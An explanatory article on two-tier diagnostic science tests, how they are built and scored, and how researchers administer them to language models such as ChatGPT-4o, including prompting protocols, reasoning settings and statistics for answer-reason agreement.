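# Comparing a language model's answers with its stated reasons on two-tier diagnostic tests

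## What is a two-tier diagnostic test, and why does it ask for a reason?

Each item on a two-tier diagnostic test has two parts. The first, the answer tier, is a multiple-choice question about what is the case or what will happen. The second, the reason tier, asks for the reason for that choice. Students usually pick the reason from a list, though in some versions they write it in their own words. Science teachers and education researchers have used these tests since the 1980s to find out what students believe about topics such as photosynthesis, chemical bonding and electric circuits. Since 2023, researchers have also given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare the models' answers with their stated reasons.

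Two-tier tests ask for a reason because a pupil can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question correctly without understanding why the answer is right. Suppose a biology teacher asks whether a plant in a dark cupboard gives off carbon dioxide. It does, because plants respire (they break down sugar for energy and release carbon dioxide) day and night. A pupil who knows this will tick "yes" and get the mark, but so will a pupil who thinks that plants respire only in the dark and, about half the time, a pupil who is guessing. In *Diagnosing Secondary Students’ Misconceptions of Photosynthesis and Respiration in Plants*, Haslam and Treagust (1987) used one of the early two-tier tests to identify misconceptions, including the belief that plants respire only at night.

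Teachers had other ways to find out students' reasons, but all of them were slow. *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students’ Misconceptions* (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015) found that, of 273 articles published between 1980 and 2014, 53% used interviews, 34% used open questions and only 9% used two-tier tests. Interviews reveal a student's thinking in depth but require a trained interviewer and a lot of time. Open questions are hard to mark, and students tend to be reluctant to write full sentences. Two-tier tests are attractive because they still ask "why?" but can be marked as fast as any multiple-choice test.

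### How an item is made

In 1971 Pinchas Tamir proposed multiple-choice items whose wrong options came from ideas that students held, and he asked students to justify their choices in writing. David Treagust, a science educator at Curtin University in Australia, turned the written justification into a second multiple-choice question and explained how to build such items in papers published in 1986 and 1988. In 1990 Tamir found that students who chose the correct option could not always justify it.

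Treagust and Chandrasegaran summarise the 1988 method in *Assessment of students' conceptual understandings in science*. The test writer first lists the statements that a student of the topic ought to know and draws a concept map connecting them. The writer then collects students' ideas from published research on the topic. If there is none, the writer asks students who have already studied the topic to explain their answers freely, and interviews some of them without a fixed script. The writer then composes the items, usually with two to four options in the answer tier and four in the reason tier. One reason is scientifically acceptable, and the others are misconceptions from the interviews and free answers. Finally, the writer uses a grid of items against statements to check that the test covers the topic fairly.

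The test is diagnostic because its wrong options are collected from students' ideas. Students who share one of these ideas can recognise it among the options, so their choice identifies it, whereas a wrong option that a teacher has made up may attract nobody, or attract students for no particular reason. Some test writers use students' ideas for the answer tier as well. In *ChatGPT-4o's Reasoning Performance on Two-Tier Test of Static Fluid*, Werdhiana, Kaharu and colleagues (2025) used a test on floating and sinking that has five options in each tier. The options in both tiers come from the ideas of students ranging from the fifth grade to the fourth year of university.

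An item on chemical bonding, which Tan and Treagust wrote in 1999 for students aged 14 to 16, shows the result. Treagust, in *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, gives it as an example. Students read that magnesium oxide, the compound of magnesium and oxygen, can serve as a heat-resistant lining for furnaces, and mark this true or false. They then choose one of four reasons, here in paraphrase:

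- A. Its lattice (the regular arrangement of particles in the solid) is like that of silicon.
- B. Strong covalent bonds join the magnesium atoms to the oxygen atoms.
- C. Only weak forces act between one magnesium oxide molecule and the next.
- D. Strong ionic forces act between the magnesium and oxide ions in the lattice.

The correct pair is "true" and D. Magnesium atoms give up electrons to oxygen atoms, and both become charged particles (ions). The attraction between opposite charges extends through the whole solid, so it takes very great heat to pull it apart. Option B rests on the mistaken idea that the atoms share their electrons. Someone who believes this should still mark the statement true, since strong bonds resist heat. But someone who chooses option C, mistakenly believing that the solid consists of separate molecules, should mark it false, because weakly attached molecules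 come apart easily.

An earlier bonding test was too difficult for the age group, so Tan and Treagust made the answer tier a true-or-false question and left the harder part to the reason tier. A student who guesses blindly has a one in two chance of getting the answer right, but only a one in eight chance of getting both the answer and the reason right.

From a two-tier test, a teacher learns which ideas students hold and how common each one is. This is more useful for planning a lesson than a class average. Treagust describes a 19-item test on qualitative analysis (identifying unknown chemicals by their reactions) that researchers gave to 915 Year 10 students who had already studied the theory and done at least ten practical sessions. The researchers found 18 misconceptions, each held by at least a tenth of the students. About a quarter, for example, thought that ionic compounds do not decompose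 on heating because they have strong bonds.

### What teachers infer from the four outcomes

Each tier can be right or wrong, so an item has four possible outcomes. The magnesium oxide item supplies a case of each.

| Answer | Reason | Name of the outcome | Example | Usual inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Both right | True, D | The student understands the idea |
| Correct | Incorrect | False positive | True, B | The right answer hides a wrong idea, or a guess |
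| Incorrect | Correct | False negative | False, D | The student slipped or was not attending |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Both wrong | False, C | The student holds a misconception, if the reason fits the answer |

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" entered this literature through Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, who published the Force Concept Inventory, a well-known multiple-choice test of mechanics, in 1992. As in medicine, a positive result can be false. A correct answer is a positive sign of understanding, but it is a false positive if the student lacks that understanding. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues report that the three physicists did not worry much about false negatives, which they attributed to carelessness, but thought false positives were hard to keep down. This is why two-tier tests usually give a student credit for an item only if both tiers are correct.

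A wrong answer with a wrong reason, the last row of the table, does not always indicate a misconception. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues diagnose a specific misconception when a student picks a wrong answer together with a *related* wrong reason. "False" with C meets this condition, because the student thinks the solid consists of loosely attached molecules and concludes that it would not withstand the heat. "False" with B does not, because strong bonds would be a reason to mark the statement true. A teacher learns less from that pair, since the student may have misread the statement or not known where to begin.

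### Adding confidence

A two-tier test still cannot distinguish a student who holds a wrong idea from one who has no idea and guessed, or knowledge from two lucky guesses. The difference between a misconception and a gap matters in the classroom because a student with a firm misconception needs to have it challenged, while a student with a gap needs to be taught the material.

Three-tier tests deal with this by adding a question about how sure the student is of the two choices. In the simplest form, the student answers yes or no. If the student is confident, two correct choices count as scientific knowledge and two wrong ones as a misconception. If the student is unsure, the researcher records a lack of knowledge, whether the choices were right or wrong.

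A single confidence rating for both choices, however, doesn't work for a student who is certain that magnesium oxide resists heat but has very little idea why. If the student says "sure" and happens to choose the right reason, the researcher will record knowledge that the student only half has. Caleon and Subramaniam, who had built a three-tier test on waves, published a four-tier version in 2010 in which students rate their confidence in the answer and in the reason separately. If each rating is either "sure" or "not sure", an item has sixteen possible outcomes. In the scheme that Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues lay out, twelve of the sixteen count as lack of knowledge, because doubt about either tier is enough. The other four are the outcomes in the table above, with the student sure of both choices.

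The extra tiers make a four-tier test take longer, and its designers advise against using it to grade achievement. As in the shorter forms, a student's choice in the answer tier can also influence the choice of reason. A student may look for the reason that best fits the answer already ticked, and be quite confident in that choice.

### Lawson's test of scientific reasoning

Most two-tier tests cover a single topic, but Anton Lawson's Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning uses the paired format to test general skills. It is among the most widely used tests of this kind. It has been used with several thousand students and in more than 14 papers, according to PhysPort, a website for physics teachers. Lawson made it for high schools, but university teachers also give it in introductory courses, according to *Resource Letter RBAI-2* (2018), a guide to assessments for physics instructors.

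The current version dates from 2000 and grew out of a test that Lawson published in 1978. CHIRAL's *LCTSR*, a review by an expert panel for an online library of assessment instruments, describes 24 questions in 12 pairs, covering six patterns of reasoning. These include conservation (knowing, for instance, that a lump of clay weighs the same after someone flattens it), proportions, probability and the control of variables in an experiment. In the first ten pairs, students choose an answer and then the reason that supports it. In one of the last two pairs, they choose an experiment that would test a hypothesis and then the result that would disprove it. In the other, they choose results that would disprove each of two hypotheses. Because neither of these pairs has a reason tier in the ordinary sense, researchers have scored the test in more than one way.

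The Lawson test is popular, but whether all its pairs work is not settled. In *Validity evaluation of the Lawson classroom test of scientific reasoning*, Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2018) found seven pairs on which students mostly got both questions right or both wrong, and five on which many got one right and the other wrong. Seven university science teachers reviewed those five and objected to the answer options, the design and presentation of the questions, and the complexity of some of the situations. Interviews with students and their written explanations supported the objections. So inconsistent answers can come from a flawed question as well as from the respondent, including when the respondent is a language model.

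### Language models, and three questions to keep apart

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from its context, which is the text so far, including the user's question and the model's own earlier replies. The software picks one piece, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. The pick is usually random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same item can yield "true" in one conversation and "false" in the next, and a single different word early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. One administration of one item in a fresh conversation (a run) is therefore only a sample of what the model might have written, and researchers often repeat it. Werdhiana and colleagues put each of their items to the model in 61 separate conversations. If a model has already answered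 the first tier in the same conversation, it computes its reason from a context that contains that answer.

Whether the respondent is a student or a model, a pair of choices raises three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Are the answer and the reason correct? Each of them is correct if it agrees with accepted science, and one can be correct without the other.
2. Does the reason support the answer? If it does, the pair is coherent, even when both halves of it are wrong.
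3. Did the reason produce the answer? A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

A stated reason can be correct, coherent with the answer or faithful without being all three. Suppose a friend asks Ruth whether the library is open on Monday. It normally is, but this Monday is a public holiday, so it will be shut. If Ruth replies that it is shut because it never opens on Mondays, and that belief is what she went by, her answer is correct and her reason is incorrect, but the reason supports the answer and is faithful. If she replies that it is open, adding that Monday is a public holiday and the library shuts on public holidays, her reason is correct but counts against her answer, so the pair is incoherent. Finally, suppose she replies that it is shut because of the holiday, but she said "shut" because she did not feel like going and only thought of the holiday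 a moment later. Her answer and reason are both correct, and the reason supports the answer, but it is not faithful. Her friend can check the calendar and follow the inference, but cannot tell from her reply that the reason is unfaithful, because she would have used the same words if it had been faithful.

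## How is a two-tier test given to a language model?

A language model can read only what is in its context, so a researcher has to turn each test item into messages and decide what else the context will contain when the model replies. Werdhiana and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot running the GPT-4o model.

### One item, message by message

The sixth item of their test concerns an object suspended in water, neither rising nor sinking. In a new chat, the researcher asked ChatGPT-4o what the object would do if someone made a hollow in it, and told it to choose the correct answer without explanation. The options were that the object would almost sink, almost float, stay suspended, sink, or float. ChatGPT-4o replied "almost float", which the researchers marked wrong.

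The researcher then sent the reason tier in the same chat, asking which statement corresponded with the choice just made. The options were that the hollow has no effect, or that the pressure on the object, its volume, its density or its weight decreases. At the end of the message, the researcher asked ChatGPT-4o to explain its choice. ChatGPT-4o picked the density option, which was correct, and added a few sentences of explanation. The researcher copied the replies into a spreadsheet and opened a new chat for the next item.

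| Step | What the model's context holds | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tier | The chatbot's built-in instructions, the request to choose without explanation, the first question and its five options | One option |
| Reason tier | All of the above, the model's own answer, the second question and its five options, and the request to explain | One option, then an explanation |
| Next item | The built-in instructions and the new item | One option |

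ChatGPT-4o therefore answered the first question without the list of reasons in its context. It wrote its explanation last, so it picked both its answer and its reason before writing any working.

The researchers told the model to choose the correct option, but in the reason tier they also asked for the statement that corresponds with its earlier choice. If the earlier answer was right, the same option satisfies both instructions. If it was wrong, the statement that best supports it may be false and a true statement may not support it, so the model may be able to follow only one of the instructions.

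The researchers ran each of the 25 items 61 times, collecting 1,525 pairs of replies. They used new chats so that no earlier answer could affect a later one. The 61 runs are not equivalent to 61 test-takers, although the study lists them beside the student groups as if they were. The same student answers every item, but the seventeenth chats about items 1 and 2 are linked only by their number, so a total score for "respondent 17" depends on an arbitrary grouping.

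### How the students sat the same test

The 438 students took the test online in their classrooms, on phones or laptops. The reason tier appeared only after a student had selected an answer, which kept students from checking the two tiers against each other. ChatGPT-4o also answered without seeing the reasons, so its test matched the students' in this respect.

A student can think about the options for a minute before tapping one, but ChatGPT-4o could not work through them in writing first. Students also remember earlier items, whereas ChatGPT-4o answered each one without access to the others. Nine of the 25 items are about pierced, hollowed-out or filled objects, so a student may get an idea from one and use it on the next.

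### What each design choice changes

If a researcher sends both tiers in one message, the list of reasons is in the context when the model answers the first question and may act as a hint. The researcher also has to decide which part of the reply comes first, because whatever the model writes first becomes context for the rest. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, asked for a diagnosis followed by the reasoning "that led to this diagnosis". In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) instead told GPT-4o to copy out the question, write its reasoning, and then give the letter of its answer. This order allows the explanation to influence the letter, which can't happen when the letter comes first.

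Kortemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-4o 54 physics tests, including the Lawson test and a four-tier optics test without its confidence questions. They submitted screenshots and put questions that refer to each other into one image, so GPT-4o saw both tiers of a pair at once. This procedure is quite different from that of Werdhiana and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o.

In a single long chat, earlier items can affect later ones. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş (2026), in *Examining chatbot-generated responses on heat and temperature*, gave a 20-item four-tier test to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard on 3 November 2023. They then gave the chatbots texts that state and correct common misconceptions, repeated the test on 9 November, and questioned the chatbots about their wrong answers. They used one chat page per chatbot throughout, so by the second test the context could contain the first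 test, the model's earlier answers and the corrective texts. Any improvement could have come from the texts, from the repetition or, because each test was run only once, from chance. The researchers waited about a week between tests because the chatbots' replies had suggested that correcting errors could take days. But waiting changes nothing in a conversation, and a chatbot's account of how it learns is poor evidence of how its developer updates it. The researchers note that their data do not support Bard's claims about its own learning.

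Each sample reply in that study covers all four tiers in a single message. Every confidence rating was "sure" or "certainly sure", so the study classified the replies by answer and reason alone.

In a 2024 three-tier study of ChatGPT-3.5, researchers asked about confidence in conversation instead. The five questions, on how cells obtain energy, were open-ended in both the answer and reason tiers. One question was whether fermentation is anaerobic respiration (strictly, it is not). After ChatGPT-3.5 agreed that it is, the researchers asked why fermentation is anaerobic respiration, and then, "Are you sure of your answer?" The "why" question treats the model's answer as fact, which encourages the model to defend it. "Are you sure?" encourages it to back down, since people tend to ask this when they suspect a mistake. ChatGPT-3.5 backed away from three of its five answers, but it is hard to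 tell whether the replies reflect low confidence or the hint in the question. A rating scale avoids this problem, although the chatbots in the four-tier study used only the top of the scale.

A computer can mark a reason the model picks from a list, but written reasons need human judges, who will sometimes disagree. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş coded 120 pairs independently and differed on five. Written reasons also show errors that a choice from a list would conceal. In the item about the hollow, ChatGPT-4o picked the correct option, that the density decreases, but explained that the object's volume grows while its mass stays the same. The outer volume actually stays the same and the mass falls. Asking for both a choice and an explanation, as Werdhiana and colleagues did, makes it possible to catch such errors.

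Models can also misread pictures, which has little to do with their grasp of science. Kortemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of text-only questions, 79% of questions with a picture it did not need, and only 49% of questions that required reading the picture. One question in a mechanics test shows a ball swinging in a circle, with the answer options printed inside the drawing. GPT-4o's explanations were often reasonable, but in 96 replies across 32 languages it picked the correct option once and the same wrong option 88 times. On a two-tier test, misreading a drawing like this would look like a wrong answer with a good reason. Describing the picture in words avoids the problem, but the description may include part of the reasoning the model is meant to do.

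Scores also vary with the language of the test items. On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese and 20% in Punjabi, the score expected from blind guessing among five options. Kortemeyer and colleagues could not check the quality of most of the translations, and GPT-4o may have had trouble reading some scripts, so the low scores don't show that it reasons worse about physics in those languages. The researchers kept their instructions in English because GPT-4o did not reliably follow the required reply format otherwise. GPT-4o often switched to English in its replies too.

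Sampling settings, of which temperature is the best known, control how randomly the software chooses each piece of text. At a temperature near zero, it almost always takes the most probable piece, and at higher temperatures it takes less probable ones more often. The more the replies vary, the more runs a researcher needs. If a model gets an item right half the time, the standard error of the rate measured over 61 runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 61), or about 6 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall within 13 points of the true one. With three runs, the number that Kortemeyer and colleagues used, the rate for an item can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Three runs were enough for their purpose of comparing averages over whole tests, but would be too few to diagnose a misconception from a single item. More runs don't add items to a test, so the 1,525 pairs in the study by Werdhiana and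 colleagues still cover only 25 items.

A researcher can reach a model through a chat product, such as the ChatGPT website, or through a programming interface, which lets a program send messages directly to the model. A chat product lets the researcher see the model as ordinary users do, but it adds its own instructions, hides the sampling settings, and may switch to a new version of the model without notice. It may also keep notes about the user between chats, or search the web, as Bard could. With a programming interface, Kortemeyer and colleagues could name the exact version of GPT-4o they tested (6 August 2024) and collect 14,022 replies automatically. Their university's contract also barred the use of submitted material for training. This matters for published tests because a model trained on the items may simply recall the answers.

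### Models that reason before they reply

GPT-4o starts its reply straight away. If the prompt asks for an answer without explanation, the model writes little more than the chosen option and has no text between question and answer in which to work anything out. Werdhiana and colleagues' instruction to answer "without explanation" therefore kept the reply short and ensured that the answer came before any written reasoning.

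With many newer models, the instruction does only the first job. These models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and the developer may hide it from the user. OpenAI calls the pieces of this text reasoning tokens and says a reply can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A user who asks for one letter gets one letter, but the model may have written several pages first. This can change what a prompt means. The medical study, for example, used the same wording for GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote its diagnosis before any reasoning, and for OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it replies.

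Whether a researcher can switch the reasoning off depends on the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, describes a setting called reasoning effort. The version of the guide for GPT-5.5 lists "none" as a possible value. According to the current version, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol accepts neither "none" nor the next level, "minimal". A researcher therefore cannot guarantee that these models will answer without hidden reasoning, as ChatGPT-4o did. But OpenAI's interface reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, so the researcher can check each run for hidden reasoning before the answer.

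The default for whether reasoning stays in the context for the next message has also changed. For models released before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's software drops the reasoning from earlier turns and keeps only the visible messages. For GPT-5.6 models, it keeps the earlier reasoning by default. On models that support both options, programmers can set `reasoning.context` to `current_turn` to drop earlier reasoning or `all_turns` to keep it. Each response includes the setting that was in effect. Keeping the reasoning works only if the second request is linked to the first or includes the full history, and only if both requests use models from the same family.

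On a two-tier test, this setting changes the model's task in the reason tier. If the software keeps the model's earlier reasoning, the model can restate it. If the software drops that reasoning, the context contains the model's answer but not the reasoning that preceded it, so the model must compose a reason from scratch. The researcher sends the same two messages in both cases and can't read the hidden reasoning in either, though the older version of the guide describes how to request a summary.

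Researchers who want a single letter may set a low limit on the length of the reply, but hidden reasoning counts towards that limit, so the model can reach it before writing anything visible. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. Other developers have their own settings and defaults, so researchers have to look these up for each model.

### A protocol to repeat

The following procedure keeps the order used by Werdhiana and colleagues and fixes the points that they left open.

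1. Use a programming interface and a dated version of the model, with web search and other tools off.
2. Set the reasoning effort to "none" if the model accepts it, and otherwise to the lowest level it accepts. Decide whether earlier reasoning should stay in the context.
3. Start a new conversation and send only the answer tier. Ask for the letter alone. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading and writing, uses the wording "Only provide the letter for your answer".
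4. Send the reason tier in the same conversation. Ask either for the reason behind the model's answer or for the correct statement, and keep to that wording for every item. Ask for the letter first and a short explanation after it.
5. Save both replies and close the conversation.
6. Repeat each item at least 60 times if the results for single items matter. Change the order of the options between runs. *A, B, C, or Stable? (2026)*, a comparison of multiple-choice formats, found that accuracy and sensitivity to option order diverge, so a high score does not show that a model's choices are stable.
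7. Decide before the first run what to do with replies that contain no clear choice. Kortemeyer and colleagues counted them as wrong (0.6% of cases), whereas *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* has a second model judge multiple-choice replies that its software cannot read.

A report of the results should include:

- the model's exact name and version, the dates of the runs, and whether the researchers used a chat product or a programming interface
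- the full text of both prompts in the original language, with any images and translations
- what the context held at each tier, including any hidden reasoning from the earlier turn
- the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the limit on length, and the number of reasoning tokens in each reply
- the number of runs per item, the order of the options, and the rule for unclear replies
- the replies themselves, or a way for other researchers to obtain them if the test has to stay confidential

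## How are answer and reason scored together, and what counts as a mismatch?

Researchers can score the answer and reason from each run separately or as a pair. Separate scoring gives the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of correct reasons. Paired scoring gives a point only when both are correct. Werdhiana and colleagues calculated both separate percentages and the paired percentage for ChatGPT-4o and for their students.

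### What each scoring rule rewards

Scoring answers and reasons separately rewards guessing. On a test of 25 items with five options in each tier, a blind guesser can expect to get five answers and five reasons right (20% in each tier), but only one complete pair (4%). Xiao, Han and colleagues, in *Multilevel Rasch modeling of two-tier multiple choice test* (2018), therefore credit paired scoring with keeping false positives down. But under paired scoring, a student who knows what will happen but can't explain it gets the same zero as a student who knows nothing.

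Partial credit gives each answer-reason pair zero, one or two points. A single point can mean a right answer with a wrong reason or a wrong answer with a right reason, and the total doesn't show which. Xiao and colleagues tried several scoring models on Lawson test results from four very different populations and found that none suited every population and every item. They recommend mixed models tailored to the test and the people taking it.

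Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of two-tier question scoring methods*, used the pattern of responses instead of adding up points. They combined two pairs of Lawson questions on the control of variables and defined six performance levels from the response patterns of American and Chinese students, from fourth grade to college. Four questions marked right or wrong can produce 16 patterns, whereas two paired scores can only add up to 0, 1 or 2.

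The choice of scoring rule may make little difference to estimates of a person's overall ability. *Measuring Scientific Reasoning Using the LCTSR* applied separate, paired and partial-credit scoring to the Lawson tests of 98 prospective physics teachers in Zagreb and got statistically indistinguishable ability estimates. The choice matters more for raw totals. According to CHIRAL, researchers have scored the Lawson test out of 24 (every question separately), out of 12 (every pair) and out of 13 (eleven pairs, plus the two questions of the last pair separately). Depending on the rule, a score of 11 is 46%, 92% or 85%.

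### Recovering the four outcomes

None of these totals says directly how often a right answer came with a wrong reason. But a reader can work it out from the answer score, the reason score and the paired score, even if the researchers never did. Every correct answer comes with either a correct or an incorrect reason, so subtracting the correct pairs from the correct answers leaves the false positives. The same subtraction on the reason side leaves the false negatives:

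- false positives = answer score − paired score
- false negatives = reason score − paired score
- both wrong = 100% − answer score − reason score + paired score

In an invented example, a researcher runs one item 100 times. The model gives the correct answer in 30 runs, the correct reason in 38, and both in 20.

| | Reason correct | Reason incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 20 | 10 | 30 |
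| Answer incorrect | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The formulas also work for averages over a whole test, provided that all three scores come from the same runs and give every item the same weight. They don't work without the paired score, because with only the 30 and the 38, the number of correct pairs could be anything from 0 to 30. The difference between the two separate scores doesn't measure mismatch either. It is 8 points here, but 28 runs have one tier right and the other wrong.

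A report of a false-positive rate should also say what the rate is a percentage of. The ten false positives are 10% of all runs but a third of the correct answers. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş cite a 1995 paper by Hestenes and Halloun that put both false-positive and false-negative rates below 10%, and they treat low rates as a sign of a valid test. But they define a false positive more narrowly than the table above does. They classify each choice as correct, a known misconception, or a distractor (a wrong option that represents no misconception on their list). A correct answer is a false positive only if the reason is a known misconception. If the reason is a distractor, the pair counts as lack of knowledge, so their scheme can produce fewer false positives from the same replies.

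### How much agreement is due to chance?

Some of the 20 correct pairs would occur even if the model's answers were unrelated to its reasons. If 30% of answers and 38% of reasons are correct and the tiers are independent, both will be correct in 0.30 × 0.38 = 11.4% of runs. The model therefore produced 20 correct pairs, compared with about 11 expected under independence.

The phi coefficient expresses this as a correlation. With A for the answer score, R for the reason score and P for the paired score, all written as proportions:

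φ = (P − A × R) / √(A × (1 − A) × R × (1 − R))

In the example, φ = (0.20 − 0.114) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.38 × 0.62), or about 0.39. A phi of 0 means no association, and a phi of 1 means the two tiers are always right or wrong together. Phi can reach 1 only if the two scores are equal. With scores of 30% and 38%, the highest possible value is 0.84, so researchers should be careful when comparing phi between items. Percentages are easier to interpret. The model gave the correct reason in 67% of the runs with a correct answer and in 26% of the runs with a wrong one.

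The 4% chance level for a correct pair assumes two separate blind guesses. Blind guessing also produces 16% false positives and 16% false negatives, so 32% of pairs will be mismatched even if the respondent has no misconceptions. But a respondent who knows nothing about the topic may guess the answer and then pick a reason that fits it. If each answer has exactly one supporting reason and the respondent can identify it, they will get 20% of pairs right and have no mismatches.

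A paired score of 20% over 61 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 10% and 30%. A blind guesser would average 2.4 correct pairs in 61 runs and would get six or more about one time in thirty, or on roughly one item in a 25-item test.

Differences between the tiers' scores are also uncertain. In the invented example, the reason score is 8 points higher than the answer score. The proportion of runs with only one tier right is 0.28, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.28 − 0.08²) / 100), or about 5 points. So 100 runs are too few to establish that the model picks the correct reason for this item more often than it picks the correct answer.

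On some items ChatGPT-4o was right every time or wrong every time. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading because a model that gave the wrong answer in 61 out of 61 runs could still have a nearly 5% chance of giving the right one. Phi cannot be calculated for such an item, because one of the factors under the square root is zero.

### Why pooling items can mislead

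If the runs of all items are put into one table to get around this, the association may come from differences between the items. Suppose a model gets both tiers of an easy item right in all 50 runs and both tiers of a hard item wrong in all 50. The pooled table has 50 pairs with both tiers right, 50 with both wrong and no mismatches, so phi is 1. That value comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the items. Neither item shows an association on its own, because its results didn't vary from run to run.

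Less extreme items have the same effect. Suppose the model gets each tier of one item right 90% of the time and each tier of another right 10% of the time, and that the tiers are independent within each item. In 100 runs of each, it would average 81 correct pairs on the first item and 1 on the second. The pooled table would then have 82 correct pairs in 200 runs, with half the answers and half the reasons correct. If the tiers were independent in the pooled table, only 50 pairs would be correct. Phi for this table is 0.64.

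The remedy is to calculate the expected number of correct pairs for each item separately and then add the results. In this example, the sum is 82, which equals the observed number, so the apparent association disappears.

### How dependent are the tiers when students answer?

Pooling students causes a similar problem. Students who know more tend to get both tiers right, so the tiers will be associated in any class of mixed ability. Measurement researchers want to know whether an association remains after they allow for ability, and they often use the Rasch model to find out. It gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale:

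probability of a correct response = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

In the model, a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a student one unit above has a 73% chance. By assumption, students of the same ability who get one question right are no more likely than the others to get the next one right. If they are more likely, the two questions are locally dependent. To check for this, researchers subtract each student's expected score on a question from the actual score. For the student with a 73% chance, this residual is 0.27 after a correct response and -0.73 after a wrong one. If the residuals for two questions are correlated, ability alone does not explain the association between them.

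Two-tier items are prone to local dependence because the second question is about the choice made in the first. A teacher wants the two choices to be connected, but *Test Format and Local Dependence of Items Revisited*, a study of vocabulary tests, explains that dependent items can inflate a test's reliability and give a false impression of its quality. Scoring twelve pairs as 24 separate questions may therefore overstate the evidence they provide. Treating each pair as a single item removes the dependence within each pair.

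The risk may be higher when the questions are successive turns in one conversation, as the two tiers are for a language model. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* raises this concern about a listening test in which people hold a conversation and receive feedback on their earlier answers, but the test's data were reassuring. After the researchers controlled for total score, the correlation between two questions averaged 0.13, and only 3.6% of 7,681 pairs exceeded the common warning level of 0.3.

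Bao and colleagues found that the residuals of most questions on the Lawson test correlated most strongly with those of their partners, as expected. According to CHIRAL, this was not true of six pairs, which raises doubts about whether they work as pairs. The same review gives the test's reliability as 0.85 when every question counts separately and 0.76 when only complete pairs count. The measure is coefficient alpha, which is close to 1 when the parts of a test agree closely. Alpha tends to be lower for a test with fewer parts. A standard correction for length raises the 0.76 to 0.86, but that figure is a prediction for a test of 24 pairs, twice as long as the real one.

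In 2015, researchers fitted Rasch models to the results of an optics test taken by 2,382 secondary students in Korea and Singapore, and to those of the Lawson test taken by 582 American undergraduates. For both tests, the best-fitting model gave each student a separate ability for each tier of each topic, which suggests that the tiers measure somewhat different things. Still, students' answer and reason abilities on the same topic were closely related, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.92 for the two optics topics and 0.99 for control of variables in the Lawson test. Reason abilities on the two optics topics correlated at only 0.44, so students' reasons on one optics topic were more closely related to their answers on that topic than to their reasons on the other.

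These results don't carry over directly to a language model. All runs of one version under the same settings have the same ability, so differences in ability cannot explain an association between the tiers of a single item, and something within the conversation must link the two replies.

### A wrong pair can still be coherent

All these statistics compare each choice with the answer key, so they detect a mismatch in correctness, where one tier is right and the other wrong, but not a mismatch in coherence, where the reason fails to support the answer. *Overview of couplet scoring in content-focused physics assessments* (2023) notes that many tests do use two-tier questions that reward consistency between the tiers, even when the first answer is wrong.

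To score coherence, a researcher needs a second key that lists which reasons support which answers. In the static-fluid test's item about the hollow, for example, the object is suspended in water, so its average density equals the water's. A sealed hollow filled with air lowers that average density, so the object rises to the surface.

The table below assumes that anything a reason does not mention stays the same. "Direction only" means the reason explains why the object would move up or down but not why it would stop partway.

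| Reason | Almost sink | Almost float | Stay suspended | Sink | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The hollow has no effect | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| B. The pressure on the object decreases | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| C. The object's volume decreases | Direction only | No | No | Yes | No |
| D. The density decreases | No | Direction only | No | No | Yes |
| E. The object's weight decreases | No | Direction only | No | No | Yes |

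Option C supports sinking because a smaller object of the same weight displaces less water, so the water pushes it up less strongly. Option B is unclear about whether the pressure falls equally above and below the object.

ChatGPT-4o's pair, "almost float" with option D, is a false negative and gets no credit under paired scoring, even though the reason partly supports the answer. A lower density would make the object rise, and the model's explanation concludes that the object would tend to float rather than stay suspended. But lower density can't explain why the object would stop below the surface, because an object less dense than water rises until part of it is above the surface.

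If ChatGPT-4o had chosen "sink" with option D, the pair would also have been a false negative, with the same score. But the error would have been different, because a falling density counts against sinking. A researcher who reads only the scores cannot tell these two cases apart.

Conversely, "stay suspended" with option A is wrong in both tiers but fully coherent, because someone who believes that a hollow makes no difference should choose this pair. "Float" with option E is also coherent, since the object does lose weight and would float as a result, but it counts as a false positive because only option D earns credit. Of the 25 possible pairs, four are fully coherent and three more are coherent in direction, but only one of these seven earns credit under paired scoring.

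Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş count a wrong answer and its written reason as a misconception only if the answer expresses one and the reason supports it. They acknowledge that some answer-reason pairs they class as lack of knowledge might turn out to be misconceptions in an interview.

Filling in a table like this takes judgement, and another physicist might treat "direction only" as a plain yes. Two people should fill it in independently before the first run, and the researchers should publish it with the results. The table also determines the chance level for coherence. On this item, random guessing produces a fully coherent pair 16% of the time and a pair that is at least coherent in direction 28% of the time.

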